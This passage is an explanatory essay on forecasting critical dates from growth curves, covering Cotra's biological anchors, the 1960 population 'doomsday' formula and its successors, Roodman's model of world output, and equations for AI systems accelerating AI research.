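Sandberg also estimated how much electricity emulations would need. Most scenarios needed far more power per emulation than a brain uses, and some needed more than the world generated in 2010. The simulation leaves out the cost of that energy, so its earliest dates are probably too early. Sandberg describes the result as largely a combination of his own guesses.

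### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the method to machine learning to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford them.

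She made six estimates of the requirement, which she called anchors, and weighted each by its probability of being roughly right. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report, and the weights come from the report itself.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
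| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | A larger amount | – | 10% |

The evolution figure is the easiest to reproduce. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, and that the average animal had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performed 10^4 operations per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 operations.

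For the brain-sized networks, Cotra multiplied the operations a model performs per second of experience by the length of each training example and the number of examples. Her central estimates were 10^16 operations per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and 3×10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. If each example lasts half a minute and there are about as many examples as parameters, the total is about 10^32 operations, which matches the short-horizon anchor. She calls the length of an example the effective horizon, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. She thought anything from a second to several years was plausible, and named this as her largest source of uncertainty.

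She also ruled out amounts developers had already tried. AlphaStar, a system that played the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 operations in 2019 without transforming the economy. She therefore assigned zero probability to requirements below that amount and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10^27 operations.

The date then depends on three trends. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's economy. Together, these trends would multiply effective computation by about 2.5 each year. The resulting median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, with an 8 per cent chance before 2030 and a 78 per cent chance before 2100. *Red teaming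 Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her alternative settings moved the median to 2040 or 2090.

In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. She had found that computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed, but at growth of 2.5 times a year, a factor of ten accounts for only two and a half years. Most of the change came from requiring less of the AI. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly lead to the rest, and that developers could train such a system on shorter tasks.

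### What reviewers found in the inputs

By 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought the original median was about twenty years too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he attributed the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30 per cent a year. The later measurements he used show 200 per cent, a tripling each year. He found that she had also left out the trend towards longer training runs, but that her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so she had roughly foreseen the boom in data centres.

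Cotra's main source was a study of image-recognition software, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress on a transformative task. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition was by then an easy one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

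Computation grew 3.6 times a year and algorithms improved 3.0 times a year, so effective compute grew 10.7 times a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the earlier forecasts had assumed a total of 3.6, while *Takeoff speeds update*, from 2025, compares a rate of 12 with an assumed 2.5. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover at 3.6 times a year and under 12 years at 10.7. When the reviewer John Crox put the measured rates into a successor model by the researcher Tom Davidson, the model gave a date of 2030.

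The anchors mattered less. Alexander reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result, because the extreme anchors cancel out. That explains why the forecast held together, but it doesn't show that the requirement was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) found that forecasts from models based on computation now centre on the 2030s, and called for independent checks on these models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out, Davidson's model and another from Epoch AI took their requirement from the same anchors.

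### Electricity, chips and capital

Forecasts of this kind assume that supply will keep up with demand, and careless projections of demand can be badly wrong. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) argued that the Internet would consume all the world's electricity by about 2062 if technology stayed the same. It assumed a starting share of 2 per cent and data that doubled every two years, but those figures imply a date of about 2025. Hardware became more efficient, so the Internet did not consume all the world's electricity by then.

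Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how large a single AI training run each input would allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, at about 2×10^29 operations. Chip production would allow about 9×10^29, limited mainly by capacity for packaging chips and making the fast memory that sits beside them. Recent runs use around 10^26 operations. If they keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach the electricity limit in late 2030. If they grow 3.6-fold a year, they will reach it in late 2031. Without the electricity limit, runs growing fivefold a year would reach the chip limit less than a year later.

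A training run of 2×10^29 operations in 2030 would draw roughly 3.4 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. This assumes that chips improve on the H100 by 40 per cent a year until then, achieve a third of their peak speed in practice, and train for 100 days. All the world's AI chips together drew perhaps 3 to 10 gigawatts in 2025. If that total grows by 50 to 100 per cent a year, as recent estimates for data centres suggest, the run would use between 1 and 15 per cent of it in 2030. The world should therefore have enough electricity for AI overall, but it would be difficult to deliver several gigawatts to one site or to split the training between sites.

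After 2030, AI's total electricity supply also becomes a constraint. If training computation grows fivefold a year and chip efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, training needs 3.6 times as much power each year unless runs get longer. Supply does not grow that fast in any estimate. Once the largest run uses the biggest share of the supply it can get, its computation can grow only as fast as the supply multiplied by chip efficiency, or 2.1 times a year if supply grows by 50 per cent a year.

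Spending could reach its limit at about the same time. With the price of computation halving every two and a half years, fivefold annual growth in computation requires spending to grow by a factor of 3.8 a year, or about 200 in four years. A run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost $200 billion in 2030. Cotra's cap on spending, 1 per cent of the economy, is about $300 billion for the United States. A run that cost $100 million in 2026 would reach the cap in 2032. After that, computation could grow only as fast as falling chip prices and economic growth allowed, perhaps by a factor of 1.4 a year. Cotra based the cap on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, but a government or company that expected transformative AI might well exceed it.

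### How much a slowdown delays the date

The delay depends on how far away the threshold is when growth slows. If N orders of magnitude remain, and annual growth falls from g1 to g2, then

delay = N/log10(g2) − N/log10(g1)

The long-horizon anchor is a threshold of 10^37 operations. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year from 10^23 operations in 2020, it would be 3.7 orders of magnitude short of the threshold in 2030 and would reach it 3.6 years later. If the growth of computation fell to a factor of 1.4 a year from 2030 while algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year. It would then reach the threshold 5.9 years after 2030, a delay of 2.3 years. The table gives the dates for this and other cases.

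| Growth after 2030 | 10^35 | 10^37 | 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| Computation 2.1× a year | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Computation 1.4× a year | 2033 | 2036 | 2042 |
| Computation 1.4×, algorithms slow in proportion | 2036 | 2044 | 2058 |

The last row is plausible because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need the same chips. If algorithmic progress depends heavily on computation, a shortage delays the date for 10^37 by ten years instead of two. Cotra's model treated algorithmic progress and computation as separate trends, so it could not represent this dependence.

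### Whether enough computation is enough

Kurzweil and Cotra both assumed that once enough computation was available, people would find out how to use it. Cotra thought it 80 per cent likely that the long-horizon amount of computation or less would suffice with 2020 algorithms, and 90 per cent likely that an amount comparable to evolution's or less would. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century.

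Cotra's median depends on that judgement. If the figure were 50 per cent instead of 90 and nothing else changed, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from 78 to 43 per cent, and the forecast would have no median date this century. Cotra wrote that she did not see how anyone could defend a figure that low. Her evidence was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used.

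In *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin (2022) doubted that the architectures of the time would scale to general intelligence. Evolution's total computation is a safe upper bound only if developers know which designs to search, and Lin argued that nobody can specify a set that contains the right design and is small enough to search. The 10^41 figure also counts only neural activity, but repeating evolution would mean simulating the animals' surroundings as well, which could take far more computation.

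Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the anchors for a different reason. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. He thought this would bring the date forward, because researchers were unlikely to wait until the 2050s for the existing approach to work. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such approach had emerged by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed the measured trends, although Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

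Karnofsky makes a more modest claim for the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He treats the date as a rough limit on how long AI will take, which a better idea could only bring forward. This answers Yudkowsky's objection but not Lin's, because such a limit still assumes that enough computation would suffice. A commenter on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, argues that if data is the real bottleneck, a forecaster can still use the model by entering a larger requirement and a trend for data collection. That is true, but the forecaster then needs a basis other than biology for the requirement.

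The low end of the range has now been tested. A run of 10^26 operations in 2026, with algorithms that have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, is equivalent to about 7×10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor, yet the world economy has not begun to double every two and a half years. Slow adoption of AI by businesses could explain some of the delay, so the result is evidence against the anchor but does not refute it. At present rates, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the evolution anchor is twelve orders of magnitude away.

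## Dates fitted to the history of population and output

A forecaster can fit a growth curve to estimates of past population and output, and some of these series go back 12,000 years or more. The critical time is one of the numbers the fit produces, so unlike a sufficiency date, it does not depend on an estimate of how much computation a task needs. The best-known date of this kind is for population, and it has passed.

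### The 1960 forecast

On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They had collected 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years, and they fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the formula is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. Its results typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. In the growth equation, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the growth rate rises almost in proportion to population and each doubling takes half the remaining time.

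Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth, as in a logistic curve. The three authors argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions. In game theory terms, a population in which everyone is linked acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, so hazards do less harm, living conditions improve and the growth rate rises. WATTBA's *Doomsday* (2026), a Dutch explainer, says more simply that more people think of more improvements in farming and medicine, so more people survive and think of still more.

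The choice of day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the 1960 article gives the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects the authors first settled on the critical time informally. With that date fixed, taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, which was easy to fit in 1960, whereas fitting all three numbers at once was hard. The 1960 article, however, reports a least-squares fit of all three.

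The authors made a more serious claim about the year. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and a forecaster in 1960 to within about ten.

Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, stresses that their article was tongue-in-cheek and that its discussion proposed a way out: a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. In 1960 it would have had to halve the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family.

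### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the population the formula gives with the actual population. The last column gives the critical time that would make the two match if the formula's other two numbers stayed the same.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Matching critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | 2023 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 | 2021 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2025 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 | 2030 |
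| November 2022 | 45 | 8 | 2046 |
| January 2026 | 205 | just over 8 | about 2048 |

Dividing 179 billion by the years left, without the exponent, gives 2.7 billion for the start of 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the forecast, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The forecast fails even with the latest critical time its error range allows, mid-2032, which implies about 33 billion people in November 2026.

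Population growth peaked within ten years of the article, at about 2.1 per cent a year. WATTBA dates the peak to around 1963, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) to 1968, and *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* to 1970. Women had five children on average in the 1960s and now have just over two. WATTBA attributes the change partly to falling child mortality, easier access to contraception, and more women going to school and to work. In the 1960 formula, better conditions always led to more people. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This criticism is fairer to the equation than to the article, which had named almost exactly the family size that people later chose.

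The gap took decades to show because population was at first higher than the formula predicted. Between 1960 and 1974 it grew by 2.1 per cent a year, compared with a predicted 1.7 per cent, and by 1974 it was about 12 per cent above the prediction. Between 1974 and 1987 actual growth slowed to 1.7 per cent a year while the predicted rate rose to 2.2 per cent, so the difference shrank. Population fell below the prediction in the early 1990s.

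The time taken to add each billion people also showed little sign of a slowdown. The fourth billion took 14 years, the fifth 13 and the sixth 12, because high birth rates in earlier decades had produced so many young adults that even small families meant a great many births. The slowdown is clearer in the doubling times. Population doubled from two to four billion in 47 years and from four to eight billion in 48, but under the formula the second doubling would have taken only about 26.

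Observers therefore long disagreed about whether the forecast had failed. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the forecast at the halfway point in 1994, though the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. *Hominid evolution* (2010) still found no clear deviation in growth since the Stone Age, but *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence to within a few years of 1960.

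Much of the disagreement comes from what each source examined. The growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, but the total did not fall below the hyperbola until the 1990s. On a graph that covers all of prehistory, even a gap of 50 per cent is hard to see. The growth rate therefore gives the earliest warning that a hyperbola has failed.

### Many dates from the same record

In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette repeated the exercise in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, using population figures up to 1998, estimates of world output, and share prices going back to 1790. Fitting the formula directly did not work, because many combinations of parameter values gave typical errors within a few per cent of the smallest, too close to choose between them.

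The critical time and the exponent are hard to determine separately because they can compensate for each other. A later critical time makes the recent part of the curve less steep, and a larger exponent makes it steeper again. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the 1960 formula, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

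Johansen and Sornette avoided this problem by choosing the critical time in advance. They plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the years left until the chosen date. If growth follows a power law, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the exponent. This method gives one best-fitting line for each date but doesn't determine which date is right. A later date fitted recent centuries better but early ones worse. They then let the date vary again, and the table shows both sets of results. For share prices, they fitted the logarithm of the index.

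| Data | Critical time | How it was obtained | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2030 | Chosen | 0.88 |
| Population | 2040 | Chosen | 1.01 |
| Population | 2050 | Chosen | 1.14 |
| Population | 2078 | Fitted | 1.9 |
| Dow Jones share index | 2068 | Fitted | 0.27 |
| Standard & Poor's share index | 2067 | Fitted | 1.3 |
| Population, with oscillations | 2056 | Fitted | 1.4 |

The oscillations in the last row were their attempt to estimate the date more precisely. They added to the curve a wave whose cycles shorten as the critical time approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Physicists have found such waves in materials that are about to break, and Sornette had used them to study stock market crashes. If the ups and downs of history follow this pattern, their spacing helps to locate the critical time.

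Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter, but it also raised the number of adjustable parameters from four to seven, for a series with only three points before 1500. Johansen and Sornette tested the result by adding or removing points at either end of the series. Seven of the eight versions gave similar dates, which they summarised as 2052, plus or minus ten years. The version that stopped at 1970 gave a clearly different date, so the result seems to depend heavily on a few points from the years when growth was already slowing.

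A more elaborate version of the formula gave a date of 2053 for the Dow Jones index. It also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. Johansen and Sornette advised readers to take the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

They thought it remarkable that population and the economy gave the same date, but the two long series are largely the same evidence. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so, as Roodman notes, the history of output until then is mostly the history of population.

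Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970. They argued that real systems always smooth out a singularity before anything becomes infinite. For example, a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In theory the wobble would become infinitely fast, but friction stops the coin shortly before that. They concluded from the slowdown that humanity had entered the transition, about 80 years before the critical time. This is a reasonable account of the population data, but if slowing and accelerating growth both confirm the singularity, no growth figures can count against the date, which leaves only the claim that some large change is under way.

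### A singularity that turns into a peak

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used a simpler method, plotting 1 divided by population against time. If population equals a constant divided by the years left until the critical time, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at that time. Extending the line to zero with a ruler gives the date, and any departure from the hyperbola appears as a bend.

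From the 1800s to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. Before about 1700, population followed a much slower curve with a critical time of 3130. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The break undermines the 1960 claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. If growth before 1700 was on course for 3130, a forecaster at Elizabeth's court would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years instead of 110, and could not have told from the earlier data that the curve was about to change.

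After 2000 the points bend away from the line, so Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

where C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes almost no difference and the curve is a hyperbola. Close to 2030, it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at C/τ, or 8.23 billion, in 2030. It then falls as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

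The forecast population peak of 8.23 billion can already be checked. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023, 2 per cent below that peak, and was growing by about 1 per cent a year. At that rate it would have passed 8.23 billion before the end of 2025. Most demographers expect a later peak, and Roodman gives the usual view that growth will slow or halt by 2100.

The mirror-image decline also comes from the choice of formula, since no data after the peak exist yet. The physicist Sergey Kapitza rounded off the same hyperbola differently and got a population that levels off instead of falling. In 1996 he predicted that the yearly increase would be largest around 2007, and he later moved the date to 2000, when the peak had already passed. Yakovenko rejects this curve because neither date agrees with the 2030 date from the straight line. He also criticises Johansen and Sornette for choosing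 their three dates arbitrarily, and finds that neither 2040 nor 2050 can match the data since 2000 if the curve is rounded his way.

Sources disagree about when the hyperbola ended. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) agrees that it described the first 290 years of the industrial era very well, but dates the change to a new pattern to about six decades ago. Yakovenko dates it to the turn of the century.

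Yakovenko offers a plausible reason why the break had to come when it did. In a hyperbola, the time scale of growth is the number of years left until the singularity, so it was 300 years three centuries ago and 100 years one century ago. Once it is as short as a human life, it can hardly shrink further, because people take decades to grow up and have children. In Ord's analysis, a minimum generation time of this kind rules out a singularity. This limit applies to people, but not necessarily to economic output.

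### World output with random shocks

Output is better evidence of accelerating growth than population is, because it kept rising quickly after population growth slowed. Roodman's estimates run from 10,000 BCE, when perhaps four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when the world produced $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars.

Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve through such data and treated the misses as errors of measurement. Roodman put the randomness into the growth process itself:

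growth rate = s·y^B + δ + ε

The first term is the growth equation. The second, δ, is a constant drift that covers wear and tear, and ε is a random shock that arrives at every instant. Shocks have lasting effects because growth continues from the level of output they leave behind. A plague that halves output also lowers the growth rate afterwards, which delays all later growth.

Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B (standard error 0.05) means that output rises roughly as 1 divided by the years left until the singularity, raised to the power 1.8. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* found a power of 2 for the years from 1 to 1973. One would expect a power near 2 if population and output per person each rose as 1 divided by the years left, since output is the product of the two.

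Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In a sample of 20 that began in 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one history and had not exploded by the year 5000 in others. The median year of explosion was 1527, and the chance that output would never explode was one in 100 million. When the simulations began from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion was about 10^−69.

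Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. They did not, because nothing in the equation slows growth as output rises. The larger the economy, the faster it tends to grow, so only an extraordinary run of bad shocks could prevent an explosion. An economy of $73.6 trillion can absorb far more bad shocks than one of $1.6 billion, so the probability of avoiding an explosion falls from 10^−8 for the smaller economy to 10^−69 for the larger.

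Roodman, who calls the predicted future impossible, says in a note to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the simulations leave out structural uncertainty. If a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the equation will stop holding and growth will level off, that reader must put the chance of no explosion at one in a thousand or more, which is at least 10^66 times the published figure. The published figure is therefore of little use for judging whether an explosion will happen, since that judgment depends almost entirely on how far the reader trusts the equation.

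Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each historical date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. If the model were right, the 14 outcomes would be scattered evenly across the forecast range. But output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four values since 1990 were low. These runs suggest that something pushes growth in the same direction for decades. The model treats shocks as independent, so its range of 16 years either way is probably too narrow.

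The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 also requires faster growth than has occurred. With B at 0.55, it requires output to have been growing by 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, 28 years before the critical time. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7 per cent a year. The curve requires 8.7 per cent in 2026. If we keep Roodman's exponent but use the growth rate g from 2000 to 2019 instead of the level of output, the formula 1/(B·g) gives a critical time 50 years after 2019, in 2069, which is outside the published range.

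### Explosion or collapse

Roodman doesn't dismiss the fit, because the equation has a basis in ordinary economics. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* gives an example in which labour, capital, skills and technology all start at one unit and together produce one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, the extra labour, capital and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to four. The next round of investment is four times as large and triples every input, so output multiplies by nine, to 36. Growth accelerates because many people can use the same idea without using it up.

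Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy. Roodman argues that steady growth depends on this assumption, and that the theory implies accelerating growth once investment can improve technology.

He interprets the infinity in two ways. The first is as a sign of the direction of growth. Output cannot become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread, but it could still rise enormously, and he considers AI the most likely cause. The second is as a sign of collapse. When he added natural resources to a simulated economy, sunlight slowly increased them, which brought the take-off forward by a thousand years. The growing economy then used them up faster than sunlight could renew them, and output crashed. From both interpretations, he broadly concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries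 of fairly steady growth suggest. Neither gives a date, because the 2047 estimate comes from the version of the model without resources or delays.

### Whether the fits carry information

One reason to take these curves seriously is that they fit much of the history of population and output with very few parameters. On Roodman's graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from a straight line. The 1960 formula also stayed within about 12 per cent of actual population for three decades after its publication, and few forecasts are that accurate for so long.

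Other curves describe the same history without a critical time. The economist Robin Hanson fitted world output with a sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. On this view, growth is steady for long periods and occasionally jumps to a higher rate. A hyperbola drawn through the jumps would fit well but would be little help in predicting the next one. In a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, population and technology grow ever faster but remain finite at every date. The formula matched population well for three decades, but by then population was growing more slowly each year, while the formula predicted faster growth. The close match around 1990 was therefore partly because the actual and predicted curves were crossing.

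Growth in the richest countries is even harder to reconcile with a hyperbola. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. He replies that economists have no good theory of why growth has been so steady. The usual explanation is population growth, but in the United States that fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and growth in output per person did not fall with it. He therefore can't rule out that the steady period is a pause, as earlier slowdowns were. But if the pause may last two centuries, a forecast with a range of only 32 years is not reliable.

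The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The last two centuries are strong evidence against the dates, because a hyperbola this close to its critical time requires growth rates that nobody has observed, but they are much weaker evidence against the feedback behind the curve, because we know which part of it stopped working. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. Since the 1960s, extra output has mostly made people richer while they have had fewer children. Growth could start to accelerate again if some other investment turned output into new ideas as reliably as raising children once did. When that might happen depends on how well machines can do research, which the figures for population and output since 10,000 BCE don't measure.

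## Dates from models of AI speeding up AI research

In the population models, more people had more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. Recent models of AI research describe a similar loop, in which better AI systems do more of the research and that research produces better systems. This loop could run much faster than the old one, because raising and training a human researcher takes decades, while a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has chips to run the copy on.

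AI systems already do some of the research that improves AI. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems at Anthropic completed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more.

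### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation from economics that relates progress to research effort. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective research effort, which counts AI workers as well as people. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β.

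The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same effort produces, because researchers have already made the easier improvements.

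As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

where k and c are constants. This is the growth equation with B = λ − β. The ratio r = λ/β shows which of the two effects is stronger. If r is above 1, B is positive and software has a critical time. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

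Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39 and B 0.39. When software quality doubles, research effort also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. The remaining ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Growth is therefore 31 per cent faster, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

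### How the date depends on B

The wait until the critical time is 1/(B·g), where g is the present growth rate. Li and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, so g is 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 per month. With B at 0.39, the wait is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months. The table shows how the wait changes when B is smaller. The last column gives the time until software is 10^13 times better, which is roughly the most improvement that physical limits allow, by Forethought's estimate.

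| B | λ, if β is 1.01 | Wait until critical time | Wait until software is 10^13 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.40 | 17 months | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 65 months | 62 months |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 54 years | 14 years |
| 0 | 1.01 | never | 16 years |

Reducing λ by 8 per cent, from 1.11 to 1.02, delays the critical time by almost 50 years, and a further reduction of 1 per cent eliminates it. Nobody can measure the returns to research precisely enough to distinguish between these cases.

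The last column is much less sensitive. When B is 0.01, a 10^13-fold improvement in software speeds up progress by only a third, and a tenfold speedup would require a 10^100-fold improvement. The curve that gives a critical time of 54 years would therefore have broken down about 40 years earlier. If B may be close to zero, a forecaster learns more by estimating when software will reach a definite level than when it will become infinite. Chan and colleagues do not expect infinite progress either. According to Li and colleagues, they interpret the critical time as the point where the model fails.

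They do take the acceleration before that point seriously. Dong Jing's (2026) Chinese news report on their paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives their estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth would take five weeks. The equation gives a similar figure, because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left and so reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the 17 months, or about 15 months.

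All these waits begin on the day AI takes over all of AI research, which the equation does not predict. If that day were 1 January 2028, the critical time would be in May 2029, and if it came four years later, so would the critical time. A forecaster who wants a calendar date therefore needs a separate estimate of when full automation will happen. Chan and colleagues report only that some experts expect it within the next few years.

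The predicted date also depends on the starting pace. A doubling time of 4.5 months means that software improves about sixfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress between threefold and sixfold a year, and at threefold the critical time is 28 months away instead of 17. "Doubling time" is also ambiguous when growth is accelerating. Li and colleagues take 4.5 months to mean the time a doubling would take at today's pace, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months. If 4.5 months is instead the actual length of the first doubling, the critical time is 19 months away.

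### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r from past progress without knowing λ or β. If software has been growing at a steady rate, then rising effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In symbols, E^λ / A^β has stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Rearranging this gives

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

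The parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calibrates r by comparing software progress with the growth of research effort.

The result depends heavily on both measurements. With research effort growing 2.2-fold a year, r would be 1.4 if software efficiency tripled each year, 2.3 if it grew sixfold, and 0.9 if it only doubled. In the last case, there would be no runaway growth.

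Effort is at least as hard to measure as software, especially now that AI does some of the work. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of running time by AI agents for every human workday in August 2026. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort, and research would go seven times as fast with λ at 1.40. Anthropic's 26 per cent suggests a much smaller effect. If people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, research would be only about a third faster. Neither figure measures effective effort. Running time includes work that nobody uses, and the 26 per cent leaves out the help AI gives people with the rest. The companies also differ, so the two figures need not agree exactly, but a range from a third faster to seven times as fast is far too wide for a precise estimate of r.

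Even an exact value of r would not fix the date. Since β is λ/r, the growth exponent is

B = λ·(1 − 1/r)

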